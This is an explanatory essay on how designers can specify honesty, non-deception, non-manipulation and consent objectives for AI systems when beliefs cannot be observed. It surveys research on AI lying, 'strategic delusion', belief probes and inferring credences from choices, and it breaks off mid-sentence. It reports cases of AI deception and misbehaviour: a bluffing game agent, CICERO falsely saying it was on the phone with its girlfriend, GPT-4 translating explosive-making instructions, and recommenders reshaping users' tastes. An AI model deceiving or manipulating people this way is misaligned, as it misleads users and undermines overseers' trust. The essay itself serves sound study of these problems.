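# Observing beliefs and other mental states when specifying safe objectives for AI

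## Which safe objectives depend on what someone believes?

An AI system's objective is whatever its designers train it or tell it to achieve. Many objectives proposed for safe AI refer to mental states. They require a system not to deceive or manipulate people, to say only what it believes, or to do what its user prefers. But nobody can directly observe a belief, preference or intention, in a person or in a machine, so a designer who writes one into an objective has to find something observable to stand in for it.

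An agent is a system that chooses actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them based on what it observes. Designers often write the objective as a reward function, which gives every outcome a score. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the score. In a chess program, the policy picks a move for each position, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. That reward depends only on how the game ended, which anyone can check from the board. A reward for not deceiving the user also depends on what the user believes, which no one can check so directly.

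A belief is a state in which an agent takes a proposition to be true, though philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what counts as one. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.9 thinks rain is nine times as likely as no rain. A measure of belief is any observable quantity that people use in place of the belief, such as an answer to "will it rain?", a bet on the weather or, for a neural network, some reading of the numbers it computes internally.

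### Objectives that refer to a mental state

Honesty is the simplest case, since on its face it involves only the system's own beliefs. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define it alongside two neighbouring properties, where S stands for any statement:

- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.
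- Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. Honesty alone is not enough, because an honest system with false beliefs will repeat them. Truthfulness does not guarantee honesty either, since a system could believe a falsehood, assert the opposite and be right by accident, but Evans and colleagues think that a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest too. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything counts as honest, undeluded and truthful, so a developer also has to ask for useful answers.

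AI companies already write objectives of this kind. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. (Anthropic calls this being "truthful"; in the scheme above it is honesty.) Claude does not lie if a user asks for a persuasive essay and it writes one that it disagrees with, because both know that the essay is a performance and not a sincere assertion. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, bars by default both intentionally untrue statements and the deliberate withholding of information that would materially change the user's understanding. It also allows a model to make up government statistics for a user's satirical article, on the ground that the user has no reasonable expectation of truth there. So even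 a rule about the speaker's honesty depends in part on how the listener understands the speech.

Non-deception depends on both beliefs and intentions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) reports that deception is usually defined as intending to cause someone else to hold a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. To apply this definition, an observer has to know what the speaker believes, what the speaker intends and what the listener is likely to end up believing. Even true statements can deceive. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell the friend about real, recent crashes. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, as well as through false statements.

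Intention, like belief, is hard to observe. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives an intuitive test for it, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would not mind switching to another policy were that outcome certain to happen anyway. Suppose a salesman falsely tells a customer that an item is the last one in stock. He would be just as willing to tell the truth if the customer were certain to buy anyway, so he lied in order to make the sale. The test works well in made-up examples like this one, but applying it to a real system requires finding out what the system would do in a situation that never arose.

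Some researchers respond by defining deception without reference to the speaker's mental states. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define it as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They say explicitly that an AI system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2025), similarly asks whether a system's signals lead the receiver to form incorrect beliefs and then to act in ways that benefit the system. This simplification is sensible for someone concerned with the harm deception causes. But the definition still includes the listener's false belief, so a designer who adopts it needs to know what the user believes, even though they no longer need to know what the AI believes.

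Evans and colleagues go further and drop both. They define an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. To show that a falsehood is a lie in this sense, one would have to compare many nearby counterfactual situations and see whether the statement varies with what benefits the speaker or with the facts.

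Whether a system has manipulated someone depends on how that person's beliefs and preferences came to change. Carroll and colleagues sort the many definitions of manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone when doing so raises its reward. It has intent when its behaviour results from something like planning for that effect. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A designer can look for incentives in the training setup without knowing what anyone thinks, but the other three features all depend on someone's mental states. On covertness, for example, Carroll and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, coercion if the person knows and does not assent, and manipulation if the person does not know.

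A less obvious problem with harm is which baseline to measure it against. If any large change in a person counted as harm, a news service would do harm by keeping its readers informed. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how a person's views would have shifted without a recommender system, and to compare the actual views with that estimate. But nobody ever held the estimated views, and they might have been more polarised than the actual ones. A stricter rule would count all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, since it is meant to change what the student believes about mathematics.

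Preference satisfaction, or doing what the person wants, also depends on the person's beliefs, because requests reflect what people believe as well as what they want. A driver who wants to get across a river might ask for the route over the bridge, not knowing that it closed this morning. A system that treats her request as her whole preference will send her to a closed bridge. To serve her, it has to separate what she wants from her mistaken belief, with only a one-sentence request as evidence.

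Preferences can also change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that a content recommender can do well by making its users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they have. The paper counts users' preferences as "delicate" state, meaning a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. One partial remedy is to ask people what they would like their preferences to be. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender take the answer into account. They add that the answer may conflict directly with a platform's interests.

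Informed consent combines several of these requirements. Consent means little if the person misunderstood what they were agreeing to, so an objective that requires consent depends on what the person believes the system will do and on whether they are willing to accept it on that basis. OpenAI says that unless explicitly instructed, its models must not covertly pursue goals that materially shape their behaviour without disclosure and consent. Disclosure can be observed, but a ticked box doesn't show whether the person understood the text above it, or even read it. Anthropic's account of deception covers false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. The second condition sensibly excludes cases like surprise parties, but applying it requires knowing what the user would say if they were better informed.

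### A hundred false statements

A designer might therefore prefer to regulate statements rather than mental states, because checking whether a statement is true requires no theory of what an AI system believes. Evans and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. They propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a contemporary AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

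An example with invented figures shows what such a rule can miss. An assistant makes 100 false statements in a month. Ninety are errors, where it has the facts wrong, and ten are lies, where it has the facts right but says something else to mislead. A fact-checking program catches 72 of the errors and 2 of the lies, and the developer removes everything it catches.

| | Errors | Lies | All false statements |
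|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Caught and removed | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Remaining | 18 | 8 | 26 |

The developer can truthfully announce a 74 percent cut in false statements. But eight of the ten lies remain, and lies now make up nearly a third of the false statements, up from a tenth. Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so a rule that considers only whether statements are true can greatly reduce falsehoods while reducing lies only a little.

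The example depends on the checker catching 80 percent of errors but only 20 percent of lies. A perfect checker would remove every lie without anyone needing to know what the assistant believed, though it would still pass the true stories about plane crashes. There seems to be good reason to expect some imbalance in a real system. A system makes errors wherever it is ignorant, including on matters that anyone can look up, whereas a competent liar picks claims that the listener cannot check. Evans and colleagues warn that a conversational system could lie to the people who know least about a topic and tell the truth to those who would notice. The size of the imbalance would have to be measured.

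The two kinds of falsehood also need different repairs. Better data may fix an error but not a lie, because a system that lies already has the facts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating what the system takes to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood that the system takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, assesses honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief and accuracy by comparing its belief with the truth, so both assessments require determining what the model believes.

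### Three difficulties

In the invented example, each false statement was already labelled as an error or a lie. A real auditor would have 100 unlabelled false statements, and several different problems could prevent her from labelling them.

The auditor may be unable to say what the label means. Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also describe a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. The spokesperson has not lied, but the company may have. An AI system built from many interacting parts could present the auditor with the same difficulty, because no single component may have said something it did not believe. *The Singapore Consensus* calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. The problem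 also arises with people. Carroll and colleagues note that the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences is hard to draw cleanly. Collecting more data does not help at this stage, because the auditor does not yet know what the data would be evidence of.

Even if the auditor settles on a definition, the evidence may fit several states equally well. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which an agent acts the same way whether a proposition is true or false, so its behaviour does not reveal what it believes about that proposition. Imagine a sales assistant that recommends the premium plan to every customer, even those the basic plan would suit. The auditor could not learn from even a million recommendations which plan the assistant thinks is best for any of them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if an unlimited amount of the data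 one could collect would fix it uniquely. The assistant's belief is not identifiable from its recommendations, so the auditor would need another kind of evidence.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why it is hard to test cleanly what a model believes by changing the belief and seeing whether the behaviour follows. After the intervention, the model may believe something new, it may be playing a role in which the new thing is true, or the experimenters may have given it a reason to mislead them. The model can produce the same sentences in all three cases.

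The last difficulty arises only when something depends on the measure. Doctors can define fever and measure it well with a thermometer, but the reading will be wrong if a child who wants to miss school holds the thermometer against a lamp. An AI system whose reward depends on a measure of belief may also distort that measure, and it need not intend to, because training favours whatever policy scores well. For example, many language models learn from human approval, which partly reflects whether the rater believes the answer. Carroll and colleagues report a suggestion that an authoritative tone wins approval for wrong answers. If so, training on approval can raise the score by making raters more confident without making the answers more accurate.

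Reward can change what a system believes, as well as what a measure of its beliefs shows. Evans and colleagues consider a system that is rewarded both for making a certain false statement and for being honest. It can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood, an outcome they call "strategic delusion". A more accurate lie detector would not help, because the system would believe what it said.

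## What counts as having a belief?

A system that is lying and a system with a strategic delusion can say the same sentence. They differ only in whether the system believes it, so telling them apart requires an account of belief. Some accounts define belief by what an agent does or would do, and others by what goes on inside it, so the same system can count as lying on one account and not on another.

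### Acting as though something were true

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses a definition that refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if

- it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and
- it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

The definition is a form of dispositionalism. According to *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), dispositionalists hold that believing something means having suitable dispositions across a variety of actual and possible circumstances. This appeals to a designer because an observer can test for belief from outside, by showing the agent the truth in some runs and comparing its behavior with its behavior in the others.

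The paper applies the definition to a small war game, which it also uses to test two methods of training agents not to deceive. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller observes its type. It defends or retreats, and its opponent, the target, sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

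| Signaller's type and action | Payoff if the target holds off | Payoff if the target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A strong signaller defends, because defending gets it 3 and retreating gets it 0. A weak signaller would like to retreat, but that would bring an attack and leave it with 1, whereas defending gets it 2. So both types defend, and the target learns nothing from seeing a defence. The chance that it faces a strong signaller is still 0.9, so it holds off, which earns it 0.9 on average, whereas attacking would earn 0.1. Neither side can do better by changing its policy alone, so their policies are a Nash equilibrium.

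In one game out of ten, the signaller is weak but defends anyway, and the target doesn't attack. Under the definition, the target then falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it acts as it would have if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak.

The same payoffs can illustrate the paper's test for intention, which the salesman example introduced earlier. Given how the target behaves, always defending earns the signaller 2.9 on average (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2), while the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak earns 2.8 (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1). If the target never attacked, whatever it saw, honesty would earn 3 and always defending would still earn 2.9. Bluffing is better only because it prevents an attack, so the signaller intends to prevent one.

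Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, put this comparison in general form. An agent following policy π intends an outcome, relative to some alternative policy π′, if

expected reward under π ≤ expected reward under π′ with the outcome guaranteed,

and if guaranteeing anything less would not be enough. In the war game the inequality is 2.9 ≤ 3. The "anything less" clause keeps side effects out. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still light the fire. If the money were certain to arrive anyway, he would not. He intends to collect the money, but he does not intend to destroy the car.

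With belief and intention in place, the paper on the war game can define deception. The signaller deceives the target about a proposition if

- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision,
- the target falsely believes the proposition, and
- the signaller does not believe it.

A weak signaller that defends meets all three requirements, which seems right. But it meets the last one for a strange reason. One would naturally explain that the signaller does not believe it is strong because it knows that it is weak. On the behavioural definition it knows no such thing. It would have defended whether it had observed weakness or strength, so it believes neither that it is weak nor that it is strong, even though it has just observed its own type. (The paper has the signaller not believing that it is "weak", which looks like a slip for "strong", though by its definition both are true.)

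Under this definition, then, an agent has no belief about a proposition that does not affect its behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone worried about deception, because a good bluffer acts the same way whatever the facts are. An observer could look for another decision that depends on the signaller's strength, such as whether it sends for reinforcements. But the observer has to find such a decision, and the signaller may have learned to bluff there too.

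The definition can also ascribe beliefs that someone doesn't hold. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 0.1 may still take an umbrella, because carrying it is little trouble and getting wet is unpleasant. She acts as she would if she knew it would rain, and she would leave the umbrella at home if she knew it would stay dry. So she counts as believing it will rain, although she thinks it very unlikely. Credences avoid this problem, but an observer has to know what the agent stands to gain or lose to work out a credence from behaviour.

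Intention raises the same difficulties, since what people intend depends on what they believe. Ward and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

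Ward and colleagues also offer a purely behavioural test for intention, in which an agent counts as intending an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this test agrees with the belief-based version for an agent that always finds the best policy, however its environment changes, and that switches policy only for a strictly higher reward. They then tried the test on GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI. Told to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana" but continued if the user had said "apple", so by this test it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4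 had intended to teach him. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence alerted it to what it was translating.

### Whatever best explains behaviour

A single decision is weak evidence of what an agent believes. A second group of philosophers, the interpretationists, holds that an agent has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. Daniel Dennett called this way of treating a system the "intentional stance". In a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, he says that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

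The obvious objection is that the method works on a thermometer, whose readings we can predict by supposing that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to report this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the reply of interpretationists like Dennett, that talk of beliefs has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. It doesn't for the thermometer, because the expansion of mercury explains the readings fully. The reply seems reasonable, but it makes belief depend partly on what other explanations are available. An engineer who understood every step of a language model's computation might find it less useful to attribute beliefs to the model than a user would. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) accepts that an explanation in terms of algorithms might predict an AI system's actions better, but argues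 that it could still be too complicated for people to follow and would not show them why the system acted as it did.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's favourite example is a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents, meaning language models that a surrounding program supplies with memories and plans. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans. If we didn't attribute that goal to the agent, these conversations would look unrelated.

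In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", the philosopher David Lewis posed a harder version of the problem. He asked how someone could work out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means by his words, starting with no knowledge of any of these. As Chalmers stresses, Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about Karl, including those about his brain. Donald Davidson, whom Lewis was answering, allowed only behaviour. The signaller in the war game behaves the same way whichever type it has observed, so Davidson's interpreter could not tell which type that was by watching it play, but Lewis's could look for a trace of the observation inside it. Lewis admitted that nobody could collect such complete facts about a person, but Chalmers points out that developers can come close for an AI system.

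An interpreter also needs an assumption about what Karl is likely to believe, because with odd enough beliefs and desires, almost any behaviour would make sense. Davidson assumed that the subject's beliefs are mostly true. Lewis would have the interpreter ascribe to Karl the beliefs that the interpreter would have formed with Karl's evidence and training, including the mistaken ones. Lewis's principle looks better suited to a language model, whose training text contains plenty of errors. But it is hard to apply, because nobody can easily say what a person would believe after reading most of the internet.

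Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on interpretationism. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. For each case they gave the model 16 different requests. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. If the model has a degree of belief about the case, a single number z between 0 and 1 should be enough to predict all its answers. So they inferred z from some of the answers and tried to predict the rest.

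Some requests came with a threshold τ, as in "recommend a test if the probability of disease is above one third". In the version of the analysis that covers these, the prediction is

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ),

where α is a general lean towards yes or no and β measures how sharply the model responds to the threshold. Take z = 0.6 and τ = 1/3, with no lean. The odds are 1.5 for z and 0.5 for τ, a ratio of 3. If β is 1, the model recommends the test with odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent of the time. If β is 5, the odds are 3⁵ to 1, and it does so more than 99 percent of the time.

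The method worked well for highly capable models. Its predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time and accounted for about 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. It did much worse on weaker models, and stronger models came closer to acting on a sharp threshold. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the predictions also stayed accurate for types of request and whole subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the equation.

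This is good evidence that, on questions with two possible answers, the best models act as if they had stable degrees of belief. It is weaker evidence about honesty. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the model's own outputs, so a model that privately took every patient to be healthy, but consistently answered all 16 requests as if the patients were ill, would fit the equation just as well, and z would reflect the belief it was faking.

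### A mark of truth inside the model

Detecting a system that tells a consistent but false story requires looking inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend doing this for language models, partly because the usual ways of getting people to report their beliefs honestly do not work on them. Economists can pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, but nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear whether a model would care about money if it could be paid. However, researchers can see all of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and can change them to see what happens.

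They propose looking for an internal representation of truth, some way in which the model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag in deciding what to output. To read the tag, researchers would typically train a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the activations as its input. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling what they find belief-like:

- Accuracy: the tags are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
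- Coherence: the tags fit together logically, and rephrasing a sentence does not change its tag.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the tags works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the tags in working out what to output.

All four criteria come in degrees, and none is enough alone. Accuracy is a natural starting point, since true beliefs would help explain why the models perform so well. But researchers can check it only on settled facts, where many other properties go along with truth, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had done well on statements without negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Researchers also cannot check accuracy on claims with no settled answer, such as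 "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", where one would most like to know what a model thinks.

We can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that tags "it is even" as almost certain should not do the same for "it is odd". However, any consistent story is coherent, so if a model kept track of what is true in the world of a novel, those tags could be as coherent as its tags for the real world.

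Uniformity matters for practical reasons, since a probe that worked only for the locations of cities would be little help in finding out what a model thinks about a job applicant. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that models lack this uniformity, representing truth differently in their activations even for positive and negative statements about the same cities. They allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation for a probe to read.

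The use condition requires that a model's internal tagging of sentences as true or false affects what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Researchers alter the model's activations to move its tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on the tag. Such tests are harder to interpret when nobody knows the model's goal, since true beliefs are as useful for misleading people as for informing them.

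Chalmers places the search for beliefs within a wider project he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. This requires identifying whole propositions rather than just active concepts, since "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model that represents "don't kill humans". It also requires identifying the model's attitude to each proposition, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. The ideal would be a "thought log", a running list of a system's goals and judgements, with credences where they exist. Chalmers thinks building one could take decades.

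Chalmers also sorts theories of what an internal state represents into two main kinds, based on information and use. On the first, a unit in the network represents cats if it usually fires when the input shows a cat, while on the second, it does so if amplifying it makes the model talk about cats. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions draw on both. On the most popular theories, what a state represents also depends on the outside world. If some other clear liquid filled the oceans of another planet, a person or program there with the same internals as one on Earth would have beliefs about that liquid, not about water. This hardly matters for most questions about honesty, and Chalmers suggests that descriptions like "the clear liquid around here" are usually enough for interpreters.

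### Doubts that language models believe anything

So far the argument has assumed that a language model could have beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns against slipping into that assumption. He argues that people see models as more human-like as the models get better at imitating human language, and that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" strengthen the illusion. Herrmann and Levinstein quote him as saying that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

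Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what training rewards a system for with how it achieves that. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans ended up tracking the truth about many things because it helped them do so. In the same way, a model might predict text well by keeping track of what is true. This reply seems correct, but it only shows that language models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may not have anything that meets their conditions for belief.

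Another doubt is whether a system without consciousness can have beliefs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief consists partly of dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, an AI system without experiences could be at most a borderline believer. Designers can avoid this dispute by using Chalmers's notion of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal for it. This notion seems good enough for most safety purposes, because a developer wants to know whether the system has the facts right but is saying something else, and that doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious.

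Role play raises a more practical problem. A language model can speak as a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in the next, so one could treat its assertions as lines in a performance rather than expressions of belief. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, gives an account along these lines, based on make-believe. If every conversation is a performance, it is unclear whose beliefs a designer should ask about. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" that has "quasi-beliefs", exists in a particular conversation thread, and is distinct from the underlying model.

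Smolin and Wilder found some support for distinguishing the beliefs expressed in one conversation from those of the model itself. They let a model reason about a case for a while, split the conversation into several branches, and compared the degrees of belief they inferred from each branch. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so a belief that describes one conversation may not describe the model in general. The objective "say only what you believe" is therefore incomplete until its designer specifies whether "you" refers to the model, the conversation or the character.

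One option is to define deception by its effects on the listener, as Park and colleagues do in *AI Deception*, so that people can object to a deceptive message without deciding what the system believed. One of their cases is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy* against people. When its servers went down for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, CICERO replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The message could make the player think that CICERO was human, and Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped its position in the game.

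This approach can count errors as deception. Park and colleagues include language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, because the models are imitating human text instead of aiming at the truth. A model that repeats the claim about knuckles may have no better answer to give. In the invented audit of a hundred false statements, many of the ninety errors could be of this kind. The 2025 survey, also called *AI Deception*, excludes such cases by treating unfaithful or nonsensical content as "hallucination", which brings the system no benefit. But its formal definition, though meant to avoid referring to the system's mental states, requires the listener's belief not to match "the signaler's belief".

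### Three test cases

The accounts come apart most clearly in cases where an agent's words and actions don't fit together neatly.

| | Behavioural definition | Interpretation | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan says her team will win but bets on the other side | Varies with the act one looks at | Probably believes that it will lose | Unknown without access to her brain |
| A model plays a doctor from 1790 who recommends bleeding | No belief in bleeding, if nothing it learns would change its lines | The character believes in bleeding, the model probably does not | Depends on how the model tags the claim as it speaks |
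| A volunteer blinks at a tone that used to precede a puff of air | Believes that the tone sounded, but not that a puff is coming | No belief needed | No belief |

Suppose a fan bets against her own team but tells her friends it will win. She would have bet on the team if she had known it would win, so under the behavioural definition her bet shows a belief that it will lose. If she would have predicted victory to her friends whatever she knew, her prediction shows no belief. But if she would have stayed silent had she known the team would lose, she has two contradictory beliefs under this definition. Interpretation works better here, because a belief that the team will lose and a wish to seem loyal explain both acts. That interpretation could still be wrong, since she might expect her team to win and bet against it for consolation in case it loses.

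A model playing an eighteenth-century doctor is the hardest case, and the most important for AI. Within the scene, an interpreter can predict every line by assuming that the speaker believes in bleeding. This fails if the user says he really does have a fever and the model drops the character to tell him to see a real doctor. An interpreter who sees only the scene will therefore get the model's beliefs wrong. A probe might do better by showing that the model tags "bleeding cures fever" as false while recommending it. But the doctor's opinions are coherent too, so a probe chosen for coherence alone might pick up what is true in the story. The user asked for the performance and isn't misled by it, so there is no deception on any of these accounts.

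In the last case, an experimenter sounds a tone before each puff of air into a volunteer's eye until he blinks at the tone alone. She then unplugs the pump in front of him. Suppose he still blinks at the tone. He would blink whether or not he had observed that a puff was coming, so the blink shows no belief about the puff. The behavioural definition still ascribes to him a belief that the tone sounded, because he blinks at it, and it would also ascribe a belief to a doorbell. Interpretationists can avoid ascribing such beliefs because a simple connection between tone and blink explains just as much as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions also rule out the reflex, since whatever links the tone to the blink does not extend to negations or to other subjects.

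Some of what a chatbot says may be a reflex of this kind. If training has made it open every reply with "Great question!", it will say this even when the question is confused or trivial. The statement is then false, but the chatbot hasn't misjudged the question and isn't hiding a lower opinion of it. An auditor who sorts false statements into errors and lies couldn't classify it as either.

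## Can beliefs be worked out from choices?

Whether a person takes an umbrella, as in the earlier example, depends on both how likely she thinks rain is and how much she minds getting wet. An observer who knows one of these can infer the other from her choice, but otherwise learns only how the two combine.

Two classic works of decision theory seem to go further, because they derive credences from a person's preferences. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in "Truth and Probability" (1926), began with something the person does not care about for its own sake, such as the toss of a coin. Suppose she prefers cake to a bun, but does not mind whether she gets the cake on heads and the bun on tails or the other way round. Her credence in heads must then be one half. Ramsey could use the coin to measure how much she values other things. If she is indifferent between a bun for certain and a coin toss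 for cake or nothing, she values the bun half as much as the cake. He could then use these values to find her credence in anything else. If she is indifferent between a sure prize that she values at 6 and a gamble that gives her a prize she values at 10 only if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.6.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Suppose a person's preferences among acts meet certain conditions (for example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C). Then exactly one set of credences represents her as maximising expected utility, where utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. But the credences are unique only if we assume that each outcome is worth the same to her whatever the state of the world. Ramsey's gamble on the rain needs this assumption too, since the prize has to be worth 10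 to her on a wet day.

### One price, many credences

Economists call a person's utility state-dependent if the same outcome is worth more to her in some circumstances than in others. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry, and a person will pay at most 0.60 for it. Let p be her credence in rain, and let k be how much money is worth to her in the rain compared with in the dry. If she buys at a price q, she gains 1 − q when it rains and loses q when it doesn't. For stakes this small, the most she will pay is the price at which the expected gain equals the expected loss:

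p × k × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × q.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)(1 − q) gives

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p)) × k.

At a price of 0.60, the left side is 1.5. If money is worth the same to her whatever the weather, k is 1 and her credence is 0.6. But if her credence is 0.4, p/(1 − p) is two thirds, and the equation still holds if k is 2.25. This could happen if she sells ice cream and is short of money on wet days, so the ticket is partly insurance. Any credence between 0 and 1 fits the price, given a suitable k.

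| Credence in rain | Value of money in the rain relative to the dry | Most she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.60 |

Offering her more bets on the weather would not help, because in every row of the table she will pay at most 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. Paying her for an accurate forecast has the same problem, because that payment is also money she receives when it is wet or when it is dry.

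The difference matters to a designer who wants an AI weather service not to mislead its users. Suppose the service tells a user that the chance of rain is 0.4, and she then pays 0.60 for the ticket. She may have believed the forecast and bought the ticket as insurance, or she may have concluded that rain is more likely than the service said. A rule against creating false beliefs should treat these cases differently, but she pays the same price in both.

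In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks her chance of surviving is one half, but he would still rather bet $100 on her survival than on a fair coin, because money would mean little to him if she died. Treating "$100 with his wife alive" and "$100 after her death" as different prizes does not save the derivation, because Savage's proof needs acts that deliver any prize in any state of the world, and no bet can deliver "$100 with his wife alive" if she has died.

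The same problem arises with AI systems, because an observer who saw only a model's bets could not tell whether it thought an event likely or had more to gain from betting on it. In the ticket equation, the log-odds of the price equal the log-odds of the credence plus log k. So k affects the price in the same way as the general lean, α, affected a language model's answers in Smolin and Wilder's equation.

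### Counting the unknowns

One might hope to learn more by watching a whole sequence of choices. Computer scientists call the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Economists work on the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields. In the model the fields share, an agent moves between states of the world and takes an action in each. Three things determine its policy:

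- its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much it values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now
- its reward for each action in each state
- its beliefs about transitions, meaning the probability it gives to each possible next state after each action.

An action's total value, Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything the agent expects to follow. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but influences that the observer can't see sometimes tip it towards another. In the standard version, the probability π of taking action a rather than a′ in state s satisfies

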